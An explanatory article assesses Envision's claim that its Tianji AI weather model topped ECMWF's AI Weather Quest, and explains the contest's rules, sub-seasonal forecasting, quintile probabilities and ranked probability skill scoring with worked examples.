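# Envision's Tianji weather model and its first place in the ECMWF AI Weather Quest

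## What Envision announced, and the background to it

In October 2026 the Chinese energy-technology company Envision announced that Tianji, its AI weather model, had ranked first in the AI Weather Quest. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Quest, a live contest in forecasting the weather three to four weeks ahead. Teams submit global forecasts every week, and ECMWF later scores them against the actual weather and publishes the rankings.

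The claim came out in two rounds. The first was a piece of Chinese publicity dated 21 October, *远景天机”登顶欧洲权威气象大赛榜首，超长天气预测获国际认可* (2026), from the finance portal 中金在线. The title means roughly that Tianji has topped a leading European weather contest and won international recognition for its very long forecasts. According to the article, ECMWF had just published the table for the latest season, and Tianji, competing under the code name Arcana, had beaten nearly 20 top teams to rank first overall across three variables. It had also come first on each one separately: weekly mean temperature over land, weekly total precipitation over land, and weekly mean sea-level pressure across the globe.

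Nine days later Envision put out a press release in several languages. In the Chinese version, 远景科技's *远景天机气象大模型登顶ECMWF人工智能气象竞赛* (2026), the company calls the model independently developed and places the result in the "latest edition" of the contest. In the English version, Envision Energy's *Envision's Tianji Weather Foundation Model Tops ECMWF's AI Weather Quest* (2026), Tianji "tops" the Quest, but in the German version, Envision Energy's *„Tianji Weather Foundation Model" von Envision gewinnt „AI Weather Quest"-Wettbewerb des ECMWF* (2026), it "gewinnt" (wins). A team can top a running table and later lose the place, while winning suggests a final result. ECMWF names winners after a season of 13 weekly forecasts has closed. For instance, it announced the winner of the December-to-February season in a March press release (ECMWF, 2026).

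Envision sells equipment whose output depends on the weather. China Daily (2026) names Zhang Lei as its founder and CEO and describes Tianji as the companion of Dubhe, an AI model for running energy systems that Zhang presented in Abu Dhabi in January. In September, according to 中金在线's *国际权威气象榜单WeatherBench 2发布，“远景天机”登顶全球* (2026), the company showed Tianji at a conference in Shanghai and billed it as the world's first "physics AI" weather model, able to forecast up to 45 days ahead. 中金在线's *全球首个物理AI气象大模型亮相北风展，“远景天机”提升AI风储一体机发电收益* (2026) reports that Envision also exhibited Tianji at a wind-energy fair that opened in Beijing on 14 October, a week before the publicity about the Quest, as part of a new product that combines a wind turbine with storage. The first place was therefore publicised during a product launch, which is a reason to look for the result in ECMWF's own tables, though not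 to disbelieve it.

ECMWF has no such product to promote. According to its *Who we are*, it is an independent intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1975 and supported by 35 states, with about 500 staff. It is based in Reading, England, and is both a research institute and a 24-hour forecasting service. It launched the Quest in August 2025. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, endorses the contest as a pilot project of its own forecasting system, as ECMWF (2026) reported in its newsletter. That endorsement applies to the contest, not to any team's place in it. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest* (2026) also lists the first year's awards webinar, which the two bodies held together on 24 September 2026.

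The code name in the announcement matches ECMWF's records. *Arcana*, the team's entry in the contest's directory, lists a leader from Envision Energy and four members from Tsinghua University in Beijing or from an institute there that bears Envision's name. With four Tsinghua people in a team of five, the model is "independently developed" only in a loose sense. The announcement's figure of "nearly 20 teams" is harder to check. ECMWF counts more than 80 teams since the launch, with over 150 models between them. But teams join and leave, and according to ECMWF's guide to the rankings, a team appears in the table for a whole season only if it has submitted forecasts up to the week in question. Nearly 20 is therefore a believable size for a single table.

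### Why three to four weeks ahead is hard

A sub-seasonal forecast covers the period from roughly two weeks to two months ahead. It falls between the ordinary weather forecast, which ECMWF takes to reach about 15 days, and the seasonal outlook for the next two to six months. Weather and seasonal forecasters each have solid information to work from, but sub-seasonal forecasters have rather little of either kind.

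An ordinary forecast works because forecasters know the current state of the atmosphere fairly well and can use the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. Their knowledge is never exact, because instruments have errors and there are gaps between them. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in the starting state grows into a large one. If an error doubled every two days, for example, after 20 days it would have doubled ten times and be about a thousand times its original size. Real errors level off when the forecast map resembles the true one no better than a map from the same time of year in a random year would. The first of the two weeks that the Quest scores begins on day 19, by which time the forecast has lost nearly all information about individual storms and high-pressure areas.

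A seasonal outlook does not need to predict individual storms. Many storms pass over three months, and their effects largely cancel in the average, leaving the steady influence of things that change slowly, above all the ocean. In a forecast for a single week three weeks away, the effects of storms cancel much less, so the slow influence is still present but the noise around it is far larger.

Most of the remaining forecast skill at this range comes from a few slow influences. The best known is the temperature of the tropical ocean. An unusually warm patch, such as the one El Niño brings to the Pacific, lasts for months and moves the main areas of tropical rain, which bends the jet streams thousands of kilometres away. Because ocean temperature changes so slowly, it is more useful for estimating the odds for a whole season than for distinguishing one week from the next. ECMWF says sea surface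 temperatures offer only "limited insights" at this range.

The Madden-Julian Oscillation has a time scale closer to that of the contest's forecasts. It is a broad region of heavy rain, with a drier region beside it, that moves eastward around the tropics and returns after about 30 to 60 days. A forecaster who knows where it is today has a fair idea of where it will be in two or three weeks. The heat released in its rain clouds also sets off atmospheric waves that change the weather in the middle latitudes a week or more later. ECMWF announced that the Quest's second year adds a forecast of the oscillation itself.

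The stratosphere, the layer above the one that holds our weather, can also help forecasters in winter, when a ring of strong westerly winds circles the pole there. Occasionally the ring breaks down within days and takes weeks to recover. During those weeks the jet stream below tends to sit further south than usual, which makes cold spells in northern Europe and Asia more likely. The stratosphere is little help in summer, when the ring is absent.

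These influences are not always present. When the Madden-Julian Oscillation is strong or the polar winds have just collapsed, forecasters have a signal to use. In weeks without such a signal, even a perfect method would barely beat historical averages. A ranking based on a few weeks therefore depends partly on which weeks they were.

People still want these forecasts because a few weeks is about how long it takes to prepare. For example, a seasonal outlook might show a raised chance of cyclones over a broad part of the Indian Ocean, and a sub-seasonal forecast can narrow the risk to north-west Madagascar. This example comes from ECMWF's March press release, and Envision's publicity of 21 October repeats it.

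### Ensembles, climatology and the record of past weather

With so much noise, a forecast of "18 degrees in the week of the 20th" would be falsely precise, and forecasters can only justify giving probabilities. They usually get these from an ensemble, which is many forecasts of the same period, each run from a slightly different starting state or with a slightly different version of the model. How widely the results differ gives a measure of how uncertain the forecast is.

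Forecast probabilities are compared with climatology, the long-run frequency of each outcome at a given place and time of year. Suppose a centre runs 51 forecasts, and 20 of them put the third week of next month in some city among the warmest fifth of past values for that week. The raw forecast probability is 20 out of 51, or about 39%. Climatology gives 20%, because a fifth of past values fell in that range. The forecast probability is nearly double the normal figure, which may be valuable to a power company, even though the week is still more likely to fall outside the warmest fifth.

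If the week then turns out cool, that alone doesn't show the forecast was wrong. As ECMWF's *Evaluation System* points out, a probability forecast is not strictly right or wrong unless it gives a chance of 0% or 100%. One can only judge such forecasts by scoring many of them together, across places and weeks, and checking whether they came closer to events than climatology did. Climatology is the baseline because a forecaster who knows nothing about the coming month can always submit it. It is hard to beat at this range, and a model that shifts the odds boldly in the wrong places scores worse.

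Working out what weather is normal requires a long and complete record of the past, which raw observations do not provide. Weather stations are concentrated in rich countries, balloons go up only a few times a day, and satellite records do not go back far enough. ECMWF fills the gaps with a reanalysis called ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of past weather over the whole globe. To produce it, ECMWF runs one fixed version of a physics-based forecast model through past decades and keeps correcting it with observations from the time. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5.

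### Dynamical models, data-driven models and post-processing

Forecasters have three main ways of producing such odds.

A dynamical model solves the equations of physics. It divides the atmosphere into boxes, computes how air, heat and moisture move between them over a few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. ECMWF's dynamical model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the centre collects 800 million observations a day, the IFS uses about 60 million of them to estimate the starting state, and the ensemble version has a grid spacing of 9 km. Such a model needs a supercomputer. It also has its own biases, such as a drift towards too much warmth or too little rain in certain regions, and after three weeks the drift can be as large as the signal.

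A data-driven model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather, usually from ERA5, to predict how the weather tends to develop, without equations of motion written into it. Given the current state of the atmosphere, it typically predicts the state some hours later, then uses that prediction as the next starting point. ECMWF's example is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which it trained on ERA5 and which produces an ensemble of 51 forecasts at a coarser spacing of 31 km. Once trained, such a model uses very little energy to run. According to the annual report, the single-forecast version is up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than a traditional model. For forecasts three to four weeks ahead, the difficulty is a shortage of examples to train on. The data behind AIFS begin in 1979, so they cover a great many hours but only a few dozen collapses of the winter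 winds over the pole.

Post-processing uses statistics or machine learning to correct an existing forecast. The standard procedure is to run the current dynamical model on past dates, compare the results with what happened, and identify recurring errors. The correction might subtract a degree where the model is regularly a degree too warm in the third week, or spread the probabilities more evenly where its ensemble regularly gives some outcomes too high a probability. According to ECMWF, the Microsoft-led team MicroEnsemble post-processes ECMWF's dynamical forecasts in this way.

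These categories overlap more than their names suggest. AIFS counts as data-driven because it does not take a physics-based model's forecasts as input. But its starting state is produced partly with the IFS, and it was trained on a reanalysis produced partly with a physics-based model. ECMWF says that from the Quest's second year, the public tables will label each entry as data-driven, post-processing or hybrid. "Physics AI", Envision's name for Tianji, is not one of the labels. The kind of model affects what a first place means, because a post-processing team's score comes partly from the skill of ECMWF's own dynamical forecast. A data-driven team that reaches the same score has done so without using that forecast.

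### What to ask of the claim

Envision's publicity of 21 October refers only to "the latest season", which could mean June to August 2026 or September to November. June to August was over by then, and ECMWF had promised the latest seasonal rankings for its webinar in September. September to November, which ECMWF calls a "bridge period" before the expanded second year, was still running on both 21 and 30 October. If Envision meant that season, it was announcing an interim ranking.

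ECMWF scores two separate weeks, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32 after the forecast starts, and ranks the teams for each. Envision's article mentions only "days 26 to 33", an eight-day period that matches neither week and may be a mistake. Either way, it is unclear whether Tianji led in both weeks or only in the later one.

Tianji's lead could be for a single week or for the season so far, since ECMWF has tables for both, according to its guide to the leaderboards. Readers can sort either kind by window and by variable. With two windows, three variables and an average of the three, there are eight first places every week, or 104 over a 13-week season, not counting the season's own tables. Leading on all three variables and on the average rules out the weakest versions of the claim, but it could still describe one good week. The date also limits how many weeks the lead could cover. Nobody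 can score a forecast for days 26 to 32 until those days have passed, so on 21 October no forecast that started after about 19 September could have counted in the later window.

Envision's article gives ranks but no scores, so it doesn't show how large the winning margin was. A team can rank first by a small margin or with forecasts hardly better than climatology. *The AI Weather Quest*, an article on ECMWF's science blog, provides another benchmark by comparing the leading teams with the IFS and with an average of several dynamical models.

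Arcana has registered three models with ECMWF, none of them named Tianji. The tables rank each team by whichever of its models did best, so different models may have taken the first places for temperature, precipitation and pressure.

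## What a team has to submit, and when

Every team in the Quest, Arcana included, works to the same weekly timetable. It begins on a Thursday, which ECMWF counts as day 1. These are the dates for the forecast of 13 August 2026, the first of the season that was still running when Envision made its announcement, based on the schedule in ECMWF's *What's next?* (2026), a set of webinar slides:

| Day | Date in 2026 | What happens |
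|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thursday 13 August | The forecast starts, at 00:00 UTC |
| 4 | Sunday 16 August | Submissions close, at 23:59 UTC |
| 5 | Monday 17 August | The forecasts go on public display |
| 19 to 25 | 31 August to 6 September | First forecast window |
| 26 to 32 | 7 to 13 September | Second forecast window |
| 37 | Friday 18 September | ECMWF publishes the scores |

Thursday is also the cut-off for data. According to ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, a team may start its model only from data time-stamped no later than 00:00 UTC that day, but the data may arrive later. This helps teams that correct dynamical forecasts, which become available about two days late. They get Thursday's run on Saturday and have until Sunday night to process it. MicroEnsemble reported having to work at weekends for this reason, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026). The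 four days also give teams with little computing power time to finish.

ECMWF largely trusts teams to follow the cut-off. Its *Submitting a Forecast* lists automatic checks on the date, the grid and the probabilities, but none on the data used to produce them. A team that broke the cut-off by using Sunday's observations would in effect shorten its forecast by three days, which would probably help a little in the first window and less in the second. Participants commit to the cut-off under ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026), which also allow ECMWF to exclude those who break the rules.

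Teams may train their models on any observations or forecasts. ECMWF's *Resources* offers ready-made weekly files from ERA5, covering 1979 to four months before the present. Teams must supply their own computers and their own data on the current state of the atmosphere.

### Five probabilities for every grid point

A full entry covers the three variables in Envision's announcement: temperature two metres above the ground, sea-level pressure and precipitation. A team submits one global forecast for each variable and window. Each forecast uses a grid with a point every 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude, or roughly 170 km from north to south, which makes 121 rows of 240 points. Each point needs five probabilities, so a full weekly entry from one model contains about 870,000 numbers.

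The five probabilities are for five ranges, called quintiles. Past values for that place and time of year fell into each range equally often. In *Clarification on using daily climatological quintile boundaries for weekly forecasts*, an ECMWF organiser told a participant, Tan, how he sets the limits between the ranges. For a forecast week that starts on a Monday, he takes the same week in each of the past 20 years, plus the weeks that start two or four days earlier or later. Five start days in each of 20 years give 100 weekly values for each grid point. He sorts these from lowest to highest and splits them into five groups of 20, and the limits lie between the groups.

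The 100 values carry less information than values from 100 separate years would, because the weeks overlap. A week that starts on Monday shares five of its seven days with one that starts on Wednesday. The 20 years also tend to be cooler than the present because the climate is warming, so the warmest range is likely to occur more than one week in five. A team can gain a little by allowing for that.

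Suppose the limits for temperature at some grid point are 16.8, 17.9, 18.8 and 20.0 degrees, and a team has an ensemble of 50 forecasts. It works out the week's mean temperature in each forecast, sorts the 50 results into the five ranges and counts them. Dividing each count by 50 gives the raw probabilities in this invented example:

| Weekly mean temperature | Forecasts out of 50 | Raw probability | Corrected probability |
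|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16.8° | 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 16.8° to 17.9° | 5 | 10% | 16.0% |
| 17.9° to 18.8° | 8 | 16% | 18.4% |
| 18.8° to 20.0° | 14 | 28% | 23.2% |
| Above 20.0° | 21 | 42% | 28.8% |

The team could submit the raw column, but its percentages would probably be overconfident, partly because of chance. If the model had no information about that week, each range would get 10 of the 50 forecasts on average, but counts of 7 or 13 would be normal, and the team would then submit 14% or 26% where 20% was right. The 50 forecasts also come from the same model and share its faults. If it handles tropical rain badly, for example, they can all be wrong in the same direction, and close agreement between them then means little. A model that has drifted warm after three weeks will also put too many forecasts in the top range.

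Raw counts can be very lopsided. In an example from ECMWF's *Quest Launch Webinar* (2025), a forecast for the central Mediterranean issued two weeks ahead had 73 of 100 ensemble members in the warmest range and none in the two coldest. A team that submitted those counts unchanged would rule out a cold week.

Teams can remove the drift by setting the limits from the model's own forecasts for past years instead of from ERA5, so that a model which always runs a degree warm is compared with limits a degree higher. To correct the overconfidence, a team looks at how often the model's past probabilities came true. Say that when the model gave the warmest range about 42%, the week turned out that warm only about 29% of the time. The real signal was then about 9 percentage points above the normal 20%, and not 22. So the team keeps 0.4 of each raw probability's distance from 20%:

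corrected probability = 20% + 0.4 × (raw probability − 20%)

This gives the last column of the table. The forecast still favours a warm week, but its probability of a cold one is no longer close to zero. Leading teams use more elaborate methods for the same purpose, some of which vary the correction by place and season.

Removing drift alone is often not enough to beat climatology. ECMWF applies no other calibration to the dynamical models it shows beside the entries, and when it scored six of them on forecasts from July 2024 to June 2025, only its own IFS and the Canadian model consistently beat climatology. After an adjustment for ensemble size, the Korean and Japanese models also beat it for temperature and pressure, so their scores had suffered partly because their ensembles were small. The contest makes no such adjustment, which gives an advantage to a data-driven model that can produce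 hundreds of forecasts with little computing, whether or not it represents the atmosphere any better.

### Entering several models, and missing a week

A team may have up to ten registered members and enter up to three models, which must be its own. It can use ECMWF's forecasts as input, but ECMWF may disqualify it for resubmitting them "without significant transformation". A team needs to forecast only one variable to take part.

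This freedom worried the advisory board, a group of outside experts that ECMWF consults on the rules. According to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #2 Summary of Results* (2025), members feared in January 2025 that a model could specialise in one variable at one range without showing broader skill. They proposed a combined category, and ECMWF added the ranking by average score over all three variables. Envision says it leads an "overall" ranking of this sort.

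To appear in the season's table, a team must submit forecasts every week under one model name. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #4 Summary of Results* (2025) explains that if a team skips a week, its model keeps the weekly scores it already has and can return to later weekly tables, but it drops out of the season's table, however good it was. First place for a season therefore means first among the models that never missed a week, and a stronger model could be absent because of one failed upload.

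*AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 of 60 models qualified for full scoring in the contest's first season and 18 of 66 in the second. To qualify, a model needed forecasts for every variable in every week, so some of the others did not qualify because they covered only some of the variables.

In practice, ECMWF has been somewhat lenient. In March 2026 a fault at ECMWF blanked the file of registered model names and blocked submissions over a weekend, and Talib (2026), in *Potential for failed submission between 19th to 22nd March*, invited teams to email their forecasts instead. Teams with their own technical problems have also been able to do this. In January 2026 the advisory board had discussed letting each team miss one week per season, as similar competitions do, according to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026).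 ECMWF said it would consider this for the second year, but its published rules still require a forecast every week.

Defining "the same model" is harder. ECMWF asks teams to make only "minimal" changes during a season but lets them rebuild freely between seasons. In July 2025 the board asked how to define the term, since the contest is also meant to encourage improvement. By April 2026 it had noticed that changes between seasons were hard to link to changes in scores, and ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #7 Summary of results* (2026) mentions a plan to ask teams whether a model had changed. Every model now needs a public summary of its method. The team can update the summary, but older versions stay online. Anyone following Arcana across seasons should compare those summaries before treating the scores as the record of one model.

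### The calendar

ECMWF opened the contest for training on 17 March 2025. It had planned to start the competition that June, but the advisory board wanted more time for preparation, so ECMWF made June to August a trial season. The forecast windows also changed from the plan in ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of Results* (2025), which was days 11 to 17 and days 18 to 25.

Competition proper began on 14 August 2025. ECMWF names each season after the initials of its three months:

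| Season | First forecast | Last forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SON 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 6 November 2025 |
| DJF 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 |
| MAM 2026 | 12 February 2026 | 7 May 2026 |
| JJA 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| SON 2026 (bridge period) | 13 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| DJF 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 |

The forecasts start in the middle of the month before the season because they cover weather nearly three weeks ahead. The forecast of 14 August 2025, for instance, covered weather from 1 September.

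During the bridge period, teams kept submitting temperature, pressure and precipitation forecasts, and ECMWF kept scoring and ranking them. Teams could also submit trial forecasts of two new variables, which ECMWF left out of the public scores. According to ECMWF's *Competition Structure*, the new variables appear on the public leaderboards from DJF 2026.

One of the new variables is the state of the Madden-Julian Oscillation. Forecasters divide its route around the globe into eight phases according to where the heaviest rain is. For the Thursday of each forecast week (day 22 or day 29), a team gives nine probabilities, one for each phase and one for the chance that the oscillation is too weak to count.

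The other is the number of tropical storm days in an ocean basin. For each day of the week, ECMWF counts the storms with sustained winds of at least 17 metres per second, then adds up the seven counts. One storm on three days and two storms on two other days make seven storm days. Teams submit the chances that the total will be low, middling or high compared with the past 20 years. ECMWF scores each basin only in its active season, so from December to February it scores only two parts of the southern Indian Ocean.

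From DJF 2026, ECMWF also releases the forecast files on day 5. During the first year, outsiders could see maps of the forecasts each week but had to wait until the end of the season for the data. The leaderboards are also due to include scores by continent, which would show whether a global first place comes mostly from the tropics, where forecasts at this range are more skilful.

### Why the forecasts have to be live

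Developers usually test a weather model on past years that they left out of its training. The model can't memorize those years, but the developers still know what happened in them. If they try 20 versions and publish the one that scores best on the test years, they have partly selected for luck. If all 20 are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best will on average score nearly two standard deviations above its true level. This problem is especially serious for forecasts three to four weeks ahead, where real skill is small and chance has a large effect on scores. A team can avoid it by looking at the test years only once, but outsiders can't check that it did.

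Tests on past weather can also start a model from better data than it would have had at the time. A reanalysis like ERA5 includes observations that arrived too late for forecasters to use, while a team in the Quest has to work with what it can get by Sunday night. ECMWF reviewed the difficulties teams had reported and listed access to timely data among the main ones, along with getting the probabilities right.

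Forecasts in the Quest are public two weeks before the first window opens, so teams can't tune their models on the weather they are predicting. A team can still advertise the best of three versions it enters, but it can't test 20 and hide the weaker results. For this reason, one suggestion at the January 2025 board meeting was to present ECMWF as a neutral place where organisations that claim superior AI forecasts, as Envision does, could prove it.

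The contest can fairly be called neutral, though Microsoft, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the China Meteorological Administration have all had both people on its advisory board and teams competing. The board only advises. ECMWF computes the scores itself, and anyone can download its code and repeat the calculation. Computing power is a bigger source of inequality. In November 2024, board members pointed out that universities can't match large technology companies, and suggested taking the cost of a forecast into account. ECMWF collects details of each team's hardware but doesn't adjust the rankings for it.

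A live contest's main weakness is that it produces evidence slowly. A season has only 13 forecasts, and they are not independent trials, because neighbouring weeks often share the same El Niño or the same disturbed polar winds. A test on past weather can cover 20 winters in an afternoon. Good results over several live seasons, and also over many past years kept out of training, would be much stronger evidence than one season's table.

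## How the forecasts are scored

After each forecast week ends, ECMWF checks which of the five ranges the weather fell into at each grid point. It compares the five probabilities a team submitted with that outcome, using the ranked probability score (RPS). The RPS measures error, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

The calculation uses cumulative probabilities: the chance that the week falls in the lowest range, in the lowest two, in the lowest three, and so on. The outcome gets the same treatment. Its cumulative value is 0 for every range below the one that occurred and 1 from there upwards. The RPS is the sum of the squared differences:

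RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)² + (F₄ − O₄)² + (F₅ − O₅)²

Here F₁ to F₅ are the cumulative forecast probabilities and O₁ to O₅ the cumulative outcomes. F₅ and O₅ are always 1, so only the first four terms matter. In his training slides for ECMWF, *Ensemble Verification II*, Leutbecher (2016) writes each term as the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast of whether the week came in below the first, second, third or fourth limit.

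Because the probabilities are cumulative, a near miss is penalized less than a wide one. A team that gives the warmest range the highest probability loses a little if the week is only fairly warm and a lot if it is very cold.

The ranked probability skill score (RPSS), the number on the leaderboards, compares the team's error with climatology's:

RPSS = 1 − RPS of the forecast / RPS of climatology

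Climatology here means a forecast of 20% for every range. A perfect forecast has an RPSS of 1, and one with the same error as climatology has an RPSS of 0. A negative score means the team would have scored higher by submitting 20% for every range.

### One grid point

Suppose a team's probabilities for one grid point, from the coldest range to the warmest, are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The cumulative values are then 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 1.00. If the week falls in the warmest range, the first four outcome values are 0, and the error is

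0.10² + 0.25² + 0.45² + 0.70² = 0.765

Climatology's cumulative values are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, which give an error of 1.20. The RPSS is therefore 1 − 0.765/1.20, or 0.36. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives this table:

| Range that occurs | Forecast probability | Forecast's RPS | Climatology's RPS | RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 10% | 1.765 | 1.20 | −0.47 |
| Second coldest | 15% | 0.965 | 0.60 | −0.61 |
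| Middle | 20% | 0.465 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Second warmest | 25% | 0.365 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Warmest | 30% | 0.765 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The RPSS is lower when the outcome falls in the second-coldest range than when it falls in the coldest, even though the forecast's error is only about half as large, because climatology's error also changes with the outcome. Climatology gives every range the same probability, so its error is smaller when the outcome is near the middle. This makes it hard to beat in an ordinary week.

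If the team's probabilities are exactly right, then over many such weeks the warmest range occurs 30% of the time, the coldest 10%, and so on. Weighting each error in the table by its probability gives an average of 0.735 for the forecast and 0.80 for climatology. The long-run RPSS is 1 − 0.735/0.80, or about 0.08.

Even a forecaster who knows the true odds, and can say that a very warm week is three times as likely as a very cold one, gets an RPSS of only 0.08 and scores worse than climatology in 45% of weeks. That score means the average error is 8% smaller than climatology's, not that the forecast is right 8% of the time or 8% more often. A score near 1 would require near certainty about the right range every week, which nobody has three weeks ahead.

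Real forecasts get scores of similar size. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) scored ECMWF's dynamical ensemble on the years 2016 to 2024, after the usual correction for drift. The ensemble scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature, 0.06 to 0.11 for pressure, and close to zero for precipitation. An improvement of 0.02 is substantial relative to these scores.

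### The cost of overconfidence

A team that assigns 100% probability to the warmest range scores a perfect 1 if that range occurs. If the middle range occurs instead, two of the cumulative values are off by 1, so the error is 2.0 against climatology's 0.40, and the RPSS is −4. If all five ranges occur equally often, the team's long-run score is −1.5.

Before the competition began, a participant, Peng_Lu, reported in *Question about RPSS Evaluation* that the scoring code gave the same result for a forecast of 100% on the warmest range everywhere as for one of 100% on the coldest. ECMWF's Joshua Talib corrected the line that squares the differences and rescored both forecasts against the actual weather in the last week of March 2025. The all-warm forecast scored −1.19 and the all-cold one −1.62. Both scores are very poor, and the all-cold one is worse because the world's land was somewhat warmer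 that week than expected from the past 20 years. ECMWF's graphs of model scores leave out anything below −1, according to its guide to the leaderboards.

Milder overconfidence also lowers the score. In the previous section's example, a team's raw ensemble counts gave 42% for the warmest range, and the corrected probability was 28.8%. If the corrected probabilities are the true ones, submitting them scores about 0.05 in the long run, while submitting the raw counts scores about −0.06. Both forecasts contain the same information about the weather, but only the corrected one beats climatology.

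On average, the RPS adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the cumulative probabilities a team submits and the true ones. A team therefore gets its best expected score by submitting the probabilities it believes, and has no incentive to exaggerate or to hedge towards the middle. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

Small ensembles incur a related penalty. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, calculated how much chance variation in the counts adds to the expected error. For an ensemble with no skill, whose members are drawn at random from past weather, their formula gives an expected RPSS of −1 divided by the number of members, which is −0.10 for 10 members, −0.02 for 50 and −0.002 for 500.

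The fair RPSS, the adjusted score that lifted the Korean and Japanese models above climatology, removes this penalty, and researchers often use it in papers. *S2S-JEPA* (2026), a paper on another sub-seasonal AI model, also adjusts temperatures for warming and describes the fair RPSS as the Quest's own metric. But ECMWF ranks the teams by the ordinary RPSS, partly because some models have no ensemble to adjust for. A model's fair RPSS in a paper will usually be higher than its contest score, so the two are not comparable.

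### From grid points to a global score

ECMWF weights each grid point by the area it represents. The points are 1.5 degrees apart in longitude everywhere, but lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a point at 60 degrees north represents half as much area as one on the equator. Without weights, the regions beyond 60 degrees north and south would count too heavily, because they contain a third of the points but cover only 13% of the Earth's surface.

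The pressure score covers the whole globe, including the oceans. Half of the Earth's surface lies between 30 degrees north and 30 degrees south, so the tropics and subtropics carry half of the weight. Europe carries very little, since the box that ECMWF uses for its regional statistics on Europe, which stretches from the Atlantic to western Russia, covers about 3.4% of the globe. A team that raised its pressure score there from 0 to 0.30, a huge improvement, would gain only about 0.01 in the global score.

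Temperature and precipitation count only at points where at least half of the area is land. ECMWF originally required 80%, but Talib found that this left too few points in North America because of Canada's lakes. ECMWF's *AI Weather Quest Python Package* dates the change to July 2025, before the competition began. The new threshold changed the two test scores above by less than 0.005.

For precipitation, ECMWF also leaves out places so dry that even the lower limit of the wettest range is 0 mm. It keeps places where only some of the limits are zero. For example, if half of all past weeks at a point had no rain, the two lowest limits are 0 mm and the five ranges can't be equally frequent. A forecast of 20% for each range then describes the local climate poorly and is probably easier to beat.

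The forecasts are scored against ERA5T, the first release of the ERA5 reanalysis. ECMWF has warned that this may favour forecasting systems built like its own. AI models trained on ERA5 may also benefit, since they have learned its peculiarities. The problem is probably worst for precipitation, because ERA5's rainfall comes largely from a model rather than rain gauges. ECMWF also compares the forecasts with two other rainfall datasets, IMERG and MSWEP, but those results don't affect the rankings. Nearly all the teams train on ERA5, so the choice of ERA5T matters less for comparing them with each other than for comparing them with other centres' dynamical models.

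#### Averaging errors or averaging ratios

ECMWF has to combine results from thousands of grid points and up to 13 weeks into one score for a season. It could average all the errors and then take the ratio to climatology, or calculate an RPSS for each case and average those. The two methods can give very different scores.

If the warmest range occurs at one grid point one week and the middle range the next, the team that puts 100% on the warmest range has an RPSS of 1 in the first week and −4 in the second, an average of −1.5. Averaging the errors over the two weeks first gives 1.0 for the team and 0.80 for climatology, and so an RPSS of −0.25.

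Averaging the ratios would also give teams a reason to exaggerate the chance of normal weather. The ratio is most sensitive when the middle range occurs, because the forecast's error is then divided by climatology's smallest error. A team with no information could submit 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% everywhere. If the five ranges were equally frequent, its ratios would average about +0.03, even though its average error would be 5% larger than climatology's.

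ECMWF avoids this in its season scores by averaging the errors first. Its evaluation page is not quite consistent, since one line refers to "mean skill scores" across the weeks while the formula pools the errors, but the published code follows the formula. ECMWF's *Forecast Evaluation* includes an example for a season that collects the forecast's errors and climatology's errors for every week and grid point, averages each set, and then divides one average by the other.

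The documentation is less clear about the score for a single week, since it lists the RPSS before the area weighting. Talib's two test scores suggest that ECMWF also averages the errors before taking their ratio here. If all the ranges occurred equally often, that method would give both of his extreme forecasts −1.5, while averaging the ratios would give them −2. His actual scores average −1.4.

This means the average of a team's 13 weekly scores isn't exactly its season score. The two should normally be close, because climatology's globally averaged error changes little from week to week. But they could put different teams first in a close race, so the season's table is the one to use for checking a ranking.

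#### Combining the variables

The "variable-averaged" score is the average of the three RPSS values, so each variable counts for a third. A model that scores 0.10 for temperature, 0.10 for pressure and −0.20 for precipitation averages zero. Overconfident precipitation forecasts can therefore cancel out skill in the other two variables.

The average excludes the two new variables. ECMWF will score the Madden-Julian Oscillation with the Brier skill score. Like the RPSS, this score compares a forecast's squared errors with climatology's, but it doesn't use cumulative probabilities, because the oscillation has no lowest or highest phase. ECMWF will score tropical storm days with a separate RPSS.

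### What the score leaves out

Part of a positive temperature score may come simply from allowing for global warming. Suppose warming has raised the chance of the warmest range at some location to 26% and lowered the chance of the coldest to 14%, with 17%, 20% and 23% in between. A team that submits those five numbers every week, without looking at the weather, scores about 0.03 in the long run. *S2S-JEPA* excludes this gain by removing the temperature trend from both forecasts and observations before scoring, but the Quest does not. The trend is real and useful information for users, and every team can exploit it, so it shouldn't distort the ranking much. However, it makes a small positive score weaker evidence that a model can predict a particular week's weather.

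A global score also doesn't show where a model has skill. A model could score 0.08 by having a little skill everywhere, or by scoring 0.40 over a fifth of the area and zero elsewhere. ECMWF therefore also publishes spreadsheets of regional scores and reports the share of grid points where each model beats climatology.

Local values don't count either. A single grid point can cover a coast, a valley and a mountain range. The score also ignores differences within a range. In the previous section's example, the warmest range began at 20.0 degrees, so a week that averaged 20.5 degrees and a heatwave that averaged 27 would give a team the same score. But weeks at 19.9 and 20.1 degrees would fall in different ranges.

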